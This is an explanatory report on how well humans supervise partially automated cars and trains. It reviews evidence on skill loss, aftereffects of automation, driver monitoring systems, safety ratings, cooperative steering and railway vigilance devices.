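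This is evidence against a large loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Limrick had no record of miles driven, and the people with the longest gaps probably drove less after renewing, since more of them lost their licenses again. If they drove 40 percent fewer miles than the people who renewed early, they crashed about 30 percent more often per mile. Their crash rate per mile would be double that of the early renewers only if they drove about 60 percent fewer miles. They were also the only group with more crashes after the gap than before it, but many of them had been banned from driving for part of the earlier period. Courts convicted some of them of driving during the gap, so those people had kept in practice illegally.

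Someone who supervises a Level 2 car should lose less skill than someone who stops driving, because the supervisor still watches traffic and drives part of the time. Drivers in the field test that Cicchino cites used their Level 2 system so little that they still had plenty of manual practice. The risk of losing skill is greater with systems such as Tesla's FSD, which also drives on city streets and could leave some owners with very little driving to do.

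Operators may also lose some skills sooner than others. Limrick summarizes reviews of skill retention, mostly from military and laboratory research, which found that people keep continuous skills for months or years but forget procedures within days, weeks or months. Steering and following another car are continuous skills, while knowing which functions are on and how to switch them off is closer to a procedure. A driver could therefore still steer well but make mistakes when taking over from the automation. The same reviews found that relearning a skill typically takes less than half the original training time.

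The nearest strong evidence on long-term users of automation comes from aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' skills at scanning instruments and controlling the aircraft had held up reasonably well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these mental skills better if they stay engaged while supervising. Other aviation research disagrees that control skills last. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a study whose title states that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills among airline pilots". Results from pilots may not transfer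 to drivers. Pilots have far more training and take regular tests, which should help them retain their skills, but flying also involves more procedures than driving, so there is more to forget. The mental skills differ too, since drivers seldom have to work out where the car is but constantly have to predict what other people will do.

Studies of Level 2 users in their daily driving, such as *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, have mostly measured attention, workload or distraction over a few weeks. To detect lost skill, researchers would have to test how well the same people drive with the automation off, before and after a much longer period of using it.

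### Learning to drive in an automated car

If initial learning matters more than later forgetting, the drivers most at risk are those who start out with automation. *Driving skills and vehicle automation* (2019), a summary from Germany's federal highway research institute (BASt), reports that most research on automation has assumed drivers already have experience. BASt commissioned the Technical University of Munich to study learners and novices, on whom the effects of automation were still largely unknown. The study mainly produced a list of questions that need research, so the greater risk to novices is still a prediction.

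This is reasonable because the reviews Limrick summarizes also found that people retain a skill better if they learned it well initially. Practice on the road after a training course also matters, as it did for Hans and Adamy's remote drivers.

Automation slows this learning by reducing practice. A new driver who lets the car drive 60 percent of the time needs two and a half times as many total miles to get the same manual experience. The effect also depends on which miles the car takes over. A highway system mostly removes easy driving, while a system that also handles junctions and pedestrians removes the situations where a novice has the most to learn. If inexperience partly explains why young drivers crash more often than middle-aged ones, automation could prolong the dangerous period for new drivers even if experienced drivers lose no skill.

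### The first minutes after automation

Researchers have measured short-term effects much more often, usually by comparing manual driving before and after a spell of automation. Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2020) analyzed data from 28 people in the University of Leeds simulator in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* Each person first followed another car manually, at up to 40 mph, then alternated between about five minutes of automation and five minutes of manual driving. Their average gap to the car ahead fell from 3.8 seconds before automation to 2.7 seconds afterwards, or from about 68 to 48 meters at 40 mph.

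Some of that change may have nothing to do with automation. Everyone did the first manual drive at the start, and no group drove manually throughout, so people may have grown more comfortable in the simulator. Comparing the two automated runs is fairer. The automated car stayed 0.5 seconds behind the other car in one run and 1.5 seconds behind in the other, and the researchers varied which run came first. Drivers shortened their own gap by 1.25 seconds after the closer following and by 0.9 seconds after the more distant following. The automated car's following distance therefore accounts for a difference of about 0.35 seconds, or 6 meters.

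The drivers copied the car's half-second gap to some extent, even though most of them considered it unsafe. Drivers who had been playing a game on a screen shortened their gap as much as those who had been free to watch the road. Drivers were also poor judges of whether automation had changed how they drove.

This looks more like a change of habit than a loss of skill. Drivers held their distance as steadily as before, and 2.7 seconds is slightly longer than the 1.2 to 2.5 seconds that Louw and colleagues give as typical. Louw and colleagues also cite *Carryover Effects of Highly Automated Convoy Driving on Subsequent Manual Driving Performance* (Skottke and colleagues, 2014), an experiment in which drivers followed more closely after leaving an automated convoy. Research on adaptive cruise control is less consistent. Some drivers followed more closely after using it, but experienced users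 in another study kept longer gaps, and there was no change in a third.

*Behavioral adaptations to lane keeping systems* included a control group, which Louw and colleagues' study lacked. Forty-eight people made eight simulator drives over three days. Thirty had a lane keeping system for part of that time, and the other 18 always steered without it. After the researchers withdrew the system, the 30 drivers wandered more within their lane than they had at the start, and their average time to collision was shorter than the control group's. The paper raises the possibility of skill atrophy, but people who have steered for years can hardly forget how in three days. These drivers had more likely come to rely on the system's help, and a test a week later could have shown whether they recovered.

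The effects were milder in a real car on a test track. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) had 17 Volvo employees play a game on a tablet while a person in the back seat secretly drove the car. After 4.5 or 14 minutes, the employees were asked to take over, and five to seven seconds later the car ahead changed lanes to reveal a narrow path between traffic cones. Nobody crashed, and the drivers began to steer at least as early as they had when driving manually, though they drove slightly faster. The longer period of automation did not delay their steering.

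Timing may explain why these drivers did better than people in many simulator studies. They had finished taking over before they saw the cones, and they were traveling at only 60 to 70 km/h. In typical simulator studies, drivers meet a broken-down car at over 100 km/h shortly after being asked to take over. The Volvo employees had also driven through the cones twice before. Pipkorn and colleagues mention another study, on public roads, in which drivers stabilized their driving within five seconds of taking over.

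Takeovers in ordinary driving can still go less smoothly. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. When the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead, the safety margin often shrank further after the driver took control. Drivers may have needed a moment to respond, but a manually driven car would also keep closing in until the driver braked hard enough.

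### Train drivers who seldom drive

Dressler and colleagues list loss of skill among the risks of GoA2, but this is a prediction. The simulator experiments by Marinakos and by Brandenburger compared manual and automatic driving over a few hours, which is too short to show whether drivers lose skill over years. Drivers in the Dutch simulation worried about boredom and reduced attention, which affect readiness to take over more than skill.

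The Kuala Lumpur collision doesn't settle the matter either. People tend to forget procedures first, but the driver and the control center may have known the ones they disregarded.

Washington's Metrorail could provide better evidence from its own records. Its operators drove every train manually for 15 years before automatic operation returned, and they still do some of the driving. Metrorail could check how the accuracy of each operator's manual platform stops changes with the time since they last drove. Because automatic operation returned in stages, it could also compare Red Line operators, who mostly supervised for several months, with operators on other lines, who were still driving. The analysis would have to compare stops made in similar conditions, since operators now do much of their manual driving when conditions are difficult.

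### The price of manual practice

Salzburg researcher Alexander Meschtscherjakov told scilog that pilots have to fly manually for a certain number of hours. He suggests encouraging car drivers to do something similar by awarding points for driving at night or in heavy rain, but doubts they would accept such demands as readily as pilots do. A railway could arrange practice more easily because it decides who drives which train and when.

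Practice in traffic has a cost if manual driving is more dangerous than supervised automation. In the invented example of good automation used earlier, supervised cars crash 0.6 times per million miles and manually driven cars once. If people drove a tenth of their miles manually to stay in practice, the overall crash rate would be

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (*m* + 0.1)

To keep this at or below 0.6, practice would have to reduce *m*, the share of failures that supervisors miss, from 50 percent to about 46 percent, which seems achievable. With the very good automation from the same example, supervisors would have to catch every failure just to offset the extra crashes during practice. As automation improves, it therefore makes more sense to practice in a simulator or on a closed track than in traffic.

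Practice should also match the skill people need, because someone could get better at taking over while getting slightly worse at driving. An hour of ordinary driving keeps someone used to steering, but it doesn't teach them to notice that the automation has failed. In Nkusi and colleagues' study, drivers who regularly answered takeover requests reacted sooner to a silent failure, even though they had spent most of their time supervising.

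### How to measure lasting skill loss

A study that separates forgetting from short-term effects would have to follow drivers for perhaps two years. Researchers could recruit experienced drivers, give them cars that can drive themselves on highways and city streets, and randomly assign half to leave the automation off. At the start and every six months after that, everyone would drive an instrumented car manually on a test track. Researchers would measure lane position, following distance, mirror checks and how soon people brake or steer for an obstacle.

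Each driver would take the test twice, once after a full day without automation and once straight after half an hour of supervising it. Drivers who have lost skill should do worse both times, while drivers who only need a moment to readjust should do worse only after supervising. A parallel group of new drivers would show whether automation slows learning.

Such a study would not need to be enormous. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups of equal size, each group needs about 16 × (*s*/*d*)² people, where *s* is the standard deviation among individuals. If braking times vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds, detecting an average delay of 0.2 seconds takes about 144 people per group, plus extra people to allow for dropouts. Testing the same people repeatedly would be harder than recruiting enough of them, because an obstacle surprises people only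 once or twice. The researchers would therefore have to save the most demanding test, a silent failure, for the end and rely on random assignment to make the groups comparable.

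## Which measures make human supervision work better?

Practice helps only if the supervisor is paying attention when the automation fails. Carmakers and railways therefore also use devices that monitor the operator, share the steering or show what the automation is doing. Researchers have tested some of these measures, mostly by recording where people look, how soon they respond or what they say they would do. There is very little evidence on whether they prevent crashes.

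### Sensing hands and eyes

A driver monitoring system has to infer attention from something it can measure. The older method measures torque, the twisting force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. A driver with a light grip may apply too little force to register, which could explain why many of the Tesla drivers in Mueller and colleagues' study already had a hand on the wheel when a reminder appeared. Anything else that pulls on the wheel can be mistaken for a hand. To check for this, testers following IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) strap an ankle weight to the wheel. Some cars detect touch instead of force, which should register a light grip, but neither kind of sensor detects whether the driver is looking at the road.

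A camera facing the driver can improve supervision by detecting when they look away. The *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, which gives European cars their safety star ratings, distinguishes two ways of looking away. In an "owl" movement the driver turns their head, while in a "lizard" movement only their eyes move. A camera system that tracks only the head will miss lizard movements, which are often how people glance at a phone.

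Cameras measure attention more directly than torque sensors do, but a driver who is paying attention may still not respond well. On the Volvo test track, reminders got drivers to watch the road, but 28 percent of them still hit the object in front of them. There is no good evidence yet on whether cars with cameras crash less than similar cars with only torque sensors.

### When to warn and when to stop the car

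IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) recommended escalating warnings, based on a review of dozens of studies. The car first shows a visual reminder, then adds a sound or vibration, then uses all three, and then pulses the brakes. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car turns on its hazard lights, slows to a stop and locks the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive. Some cars at the time switched the automation off when the driver ignored the warnings, which would have left nobody steering if the driver had fainted. IIHS wanted carmakers to adopt its recommendations together because adopting only some could, as in this example, make a system more dangerous.

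IIHS turned much of this advice into a rating in 2024. Euro NCAP grades Level 2 systems separately from its star ratings, using its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026). The table compares the two organizations' criteria.

| | IIHS, for a "good" rating in the category | Euro NCAP, to earn points |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | Detects hands off the wheel and isn't fooled by a weight | Detects hands on the wheel; no points for torque sensing alone |
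| One long look away | Warning through two senses within 10 seconds | Warning or other response after 3 to 4 seconds, or up to 1.5 times as long with the automation on |
| Repeated short looks away | No requirement | Responds when they add up to 10 seconds within 30 |
| Driver ignores warnings | Starts slowing within 35 seconds, calls for help | Brings the car to a controlled stop or a crawl; extra points for changing lanes first |
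| Lockout | After the emergency slowdown begins | Bonus points for a lockout after three distractions within 30 minutes |

The difference in timing is large. At 110 km/h, a car travels 138 meters in 4.5 seconds, 306 meters in 10 seconds, and more than a kilometer in 35 seconds.

A system using Euro NCAP's limit on repeated short looks away from the road might have detected the San Antonio driver's inattention. His brief glances at the road kept resetting Ford's timer, but he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact, more than the limit of 10. If those looks away were evenly spread, the system would have responded between 9 and 15 seconds before impact, early enough for him to stop. But he soon looked away again after the last warning he received, so another warning might not have helped.

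A lockout is meant for drivers like this. The Tesla drivers in Mueller and colleagues' study learned to avoid lockouts by responding promptly to reminders. That wouldn't work with the lockout in Euro NCAP's bonus, which depends on how often the driver is distracted. It is still unknown whether such a lockout makes people watch the road or just annoys them enough to buy a different car.

Neither set of criteria would necessarily have prevented the Philadelphia crash, in which the camera system apparently mistook looking at a phone near the top of the steering wheel for looking at the road. Euro NCAP gives points for detecting phones held high on the wheel or in view of the windshield, but only if they are left or right of center, so a system could earn those points and still miss a phone held straight ahead. NTSB (2026) has asked NHTSA to require systems that can distinguish looking at a phone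 from looking at the road, warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and time their warnings to minimize how long drivers look away.

### What the ratings say about cars on sale

IIHS's *partial automation safeguards* page lists ratings for 14 systems in cars from the 2021 to 2024 model years. One is rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. When IIHS published the first results, it said that carmakers already knew how to fix the problems, because at least one system had done well in each category (IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*).

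A system's overall IIHS rating is an unreliable guide to how well it monitors the driver. BlueCruise in the Mustang Mach-E, the model in both fatal Ford crashes, is rated poor overall, but it earned "acceptable" for driver monitoring, the best result any system achieved, and "good" for attention reminders. Its poor score for safety features, which include keeping emergency braking on while the automation is driving, adds 50 demerits, enough on its own for a poor overall rating. In the reminder test, the driver stops paying attention and stays that way, so a system can get top marks without dealing with a driver who keeps glancing up for a fraction of a second.

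Neither IIHS nor Euro NCAP measures how ordinary owners behave. IIHS's testers follow a script, and Euro NCAP relies on evidence from the carmaker, backed by spot checks. A good result means the car has the right equipment, but the people who buy it may still supervise it poorly.

### Braking earlier for a distracted driver

Euro NCAP also rewards a measure that doesn't depend on the driver responding. When the driver looks away for a second, the car can trigger its collision warning or emergency braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver.

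Starting emergency braking slightly earlier when the driver isn't looking could substantially reduce the impact speed in a high-speed crash. In NTSB's example, a car traveling at 74 mph began emergency braking 45 meters from an obstacle and hit it at about 39 mph. Braking 0.2 seconds sooner would have given the car another 6.6 meters and reduced the impact speed to about 30 mph. Making emergency braking this sensitive all the time would cause more false alarms, but they are more acceptable when the driver isn't looking.

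Earlier braking helps only if the car detects the obstacle, which the San Antonio Ford did not. It also changes the purpose of monitoring, with more reliance on the car as a backup and less on getting the driver to pay attention. In manual driving, for example, Euro NCAP lets a carmaker suppress further distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first, if the car also adjusts its protective systems.

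### Letting the driver steer too

Some Level 2 systems switch off their automatic steering when the driver turns the wheel slightly. Others keep steering assistance on while the driver moves the car within its lane, which IIHS calls cooperative steering. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used one kind or the other.

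Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed cooperative steering, while GM's and Tesla's did not. Each pair included one system that required hands on the wheel and one that allowed hands-free driving, so the hands-on requirement is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The owners watched videos of highway driving with the automation on and said what they would do. In one video, the road was clear. In the others, the car passed a pickup and trailer that either drove steadily along the edge of their lane or weaved in and out of it.

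| Owners with cooperative steering, compared with the others | Clear road | Steady pickup | Weaving pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would steer to one side of the lane | 36% more likely | 26% more likely | 29% more likely |
| Would keep their hands off the wheel | About the same | 40% less likely | 48% less likely |

Most owners thought their system allowed cooperative steering, whether or not it did. So if the design affects their behavior, it probably does so through habit rather than their beliefs about the car. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people become reluctant to intervene when they have to keep turning the system back on. The drivers in Lee and colleagues' study waited to brake for a similar reason.

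The survey measured what owners said they would do, not how they drove. People who know they are watching a video about a dangerous pickup are likely to say they would put their hands on the wheel. Each group included only two brands, so the results could also reflect the kind of people who buy Teslas or GMs. The greater willingness to steer even on a clear road could be a useful habit, or a sign that the owners already differed.

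George and colleagues measured drivers' responses and found that sharing the wheel made them react sooner, which supports the idea. The benefit may be small when a car fails to brake, because holding the wheel made no detectable difference on the Volvo test track.

### Showing what the car has detected

A driver could correct a silent failure sooner if the car revealed that it had not seen the hazard. Wang and colleagues tested this in their simulator experiment on silent failures. They divided the 48 drivers into four groups of 12 and projected different information onto the view of the road:

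- Nothing.
- Colored boxes around the people, vehicles and signs that the car had detected.
- A green line showing where the car would go in the next three to five seconds, with an area showing its stopping distance.
- Both the boxes and the line.

When the automation failed, the box around the hazard was missing, the green line ran into the hazard, or both. No alarm sounded.

Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers who saw no display, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Adding the green line seemed to cancel much of this benefit, perhaps because it cluttered the view. The type of display made no statistically significant difference to whether drivers took over. But with so few drivers per group, the experiment had only a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so a useful benefit is still possible.

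Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped by making drivers more aware, because drivers who rated their awareness higher took over more often. But drivers gave these ratings after each event, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well report having been more aware than someone who has just hit one. Good responses could therefore have raised the ratings.

The green line, with or without the boxes, also made drivers trust the automation more, by 16 to 21 points on a scale where the average was 46. Higher trust could do harm if the display does not also make drivers respond better. On the Volvo track, all the drivers who crashed had reported high trust.

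The boxes also require the driver to notice when one is missing, which Foroughi and colleagues' experiment suggests is hard. The green line shows the mistake directly, and Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which projecting the planned path did improve responses to silent failures. A similar display could show when the car is going to brake, information of the kind some drivers in the Dutch train simulation had asked for.

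### The dead-man's handle and the vigilance button

Railways have monitored drivers for much longer than carmakers have. The driver has to keep pressing a dead-man's handle or pedal, and the train brakes if the pressure stops. The device is meant to stop the train if the driver collapses, but a collapsed driver may keep pressing. *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* (Mok, 2024) describes this failure in the 2016 Croydon tram crash in London, which killed seven people. The driver had lost awareness but was still pressing the controller hard enough to keep the tram moving.

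A vigilance device requires the driver to act instead of applying constant pressure. On British main line trains, moving the controls resets a timer. If the driver does nothing for long enough, a light flashes and a bell rings. If the driver doesn't then release the pedal and press it again, the train brakes. Mok puts the total delay at up to 65 seconds. At 125 mph, a train travels 3.6 km in that time, and at a deceleration of 1 m/s² it needs another 1.6 km to stop.

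Mok writes that acknowledging the device easily becomes "a routine gesture". This is probably because the correct response never depends on what is happening outside. Pressing the pedal when the light flashes resets the timer whether the line is clear or blocked by a tree, and after thousands of repetitions it takes almost no thought. Automatic train operation could make the problem worse, because a driver who no longer moves the controls between stations has to press the pedal more often to reset the timer.

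The device can still do its original job of stopping the train when the driver is unconscious and not pressing anything, and stopping is usually safe. But the device doesn't show that a conscious driver is watching the track. In 2013, two coal train drivers in Australia disabled their devices and read a newspaper.

Mok proposes using sensors to detect signs of sleep, and calculates that they could identify a sleeping driver in 2 seconds instead of 65. The 2-second figure is a design target, not a test result.

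### Alertness sensors in a locomotive cab

A US test shows that target may be hard to reach. Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, tried two kinds of sensor on nine passenger locomotive engineers. In a full-size simulator, the engineers made a deliberately boring late-night run of about two hours in each direction, with no station stops and little to do apart from slowing for temporary speed limits and reporting things like a shopping cart on the track.

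A single camera above the controls monitored all nine engineers. Five of them also wore glasses with small cameras pointed at their eyes.

The fixed camera followed the engineers' heads well most of the time, but it tracked their pupils poorly for more than half of every session. It also lost one engineer's face for nearly four and a half minutes, in which a train at 80 mph would cover about six miles. The engineers often stood up or moved around, especially when they were getting tired, so the camera tended to lose them when the information mattered most. Its data couldn't distinguish an engineer who had stood up to stay awake from one who had collapsed.

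The glasses moved with the engineer but slipped out of place. They failed to detect one person's pupils for almost five minutes and recorded another person's eyes as closed for more than three minutes. The video showed that this second reading was wrong. The engineers also found the glasses uncomfortable.

The fixed camera recorded 64 periods of inattention longer than 10 seconds. Six came from the four engineers without glasses and 58 from the five with them. The second group may have been less attentive, but the infrared lights on the camera and the glasses probably interfered with each other. If the camera had sounded an alarm each time, many alarms could have been false, giving the engineers good reason to start ignoring them.

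Dunn and colleagues concluded that neither system was reliable enough for real trains. Several cameras would probably work better than one but would cost more. The experiment tested only the quality of the data, so even a perfect result would not have shown whether alerts keep an engineer attentive or help them respond to an obstacle.

### Training, breaks and a second person

Training seems to work best when it is specific. DeGuzman's drivers, for example, learned to recognize the situations in which their car would fail. But a general classroom session made almost no difference on the Volvo track.

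Regular takeovers may work better than explanations, since drivers in Nkusi and colleagues' study reacted sooner to a silent failure if they were used to takeover requests. But those drivers got a request every five minutes, and few car owners would tolerate that. A company could require regular takeovers of its safety operators, for example by having them handle planned failures on a test track before each shift.

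Limiting how long operators watch could reduce the vigilance decrement. Greenlee and colleagues' experiment, in which detection fell by 30 percent over 40 minutes, gives a rough idea of the benefit. If the decline is steady and a new operator starts fresh, one operator would average 85 percent of the starting detection rate over the 40 minutes, while two who swapped after 20 minutes would average 92.5 percent. The real gain may be smaller, since much of the decline can happen early and the new operator needs time to understand the traffic. Researchers could easily test this, but there is little direct evidence on rotating the supervisors of cars or trains.

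A second person in the vehicle could help more. If two operators each miss 20 percent of failures independently, together they miss only 4 percent. But each may watch less carefully because the other is there, and if the second person just trusts the first, the pair still misses 20 percent. Uber removed a possible safeguard when it took the second employee out of its test cars, but one crash can't show how much that person had contributed. The dispute over the US rule showed that the evidence on two-person freight crews is no better.

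### Does monitoring only treat the symptom?

Building on Bainbridge's argument, one could object that these measures make people do a job they should never have been given. On this view, using a camera to warn drivers who look away blames them for a predictable result of the design. IIHS itself says that partial automation makes it easier for drivers' attention to wander, and that there is no evidence it makes driving safer. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* likewise presents distraction as a possible effect of driver assistance.

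Warnings can bring a driver's eyes back to the road without making the driver respond in time, so the objection is largely right about them. Monitoring can still help, because millions of people already own these cars and any reduction in *m*, the share of failures drivers miss, makes supervised driving safer.

That doesn't necessarily make it safer than the alternatives. In the earlier invented example of good automation, supervised cars crash 0.6 times per million miles, and manually driven cars with protective automation crash 0.5 times. Monitoring would have to reduce *m* from 50 to 40 percent for supervised cars to match the manually driven ones. None of the measures described here has a proven effect of that size on real failures.

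Some measures change the supervisor's job itself. Cooperative steering leaves part of the driving to the driver. In 2020, IIHS advised carmakers to leave lane changes and overtaking to the driver, even where the car could do them safely, because people lose track of traffic when they only have to flick a lever. NTSB has asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that promote "driver engagement by design" and set maximum speeds according to what a system can handle. Under such a limit, a car that can't respond to stopped vehicles above 65 mph might not be allowed to drive itself at 75.

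Carmakers have a commercial reason to resist such measures, since buyers pay for automation that does more. Euro NCAP tries to offset this by scoring both how much the car assists and how well it keeps the driver engaged, each out of 100, and counting only the lower score toward the final grade. If a car scores 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement, only the 60 counts, so more automation would not improve its grade unless engagement also improved.
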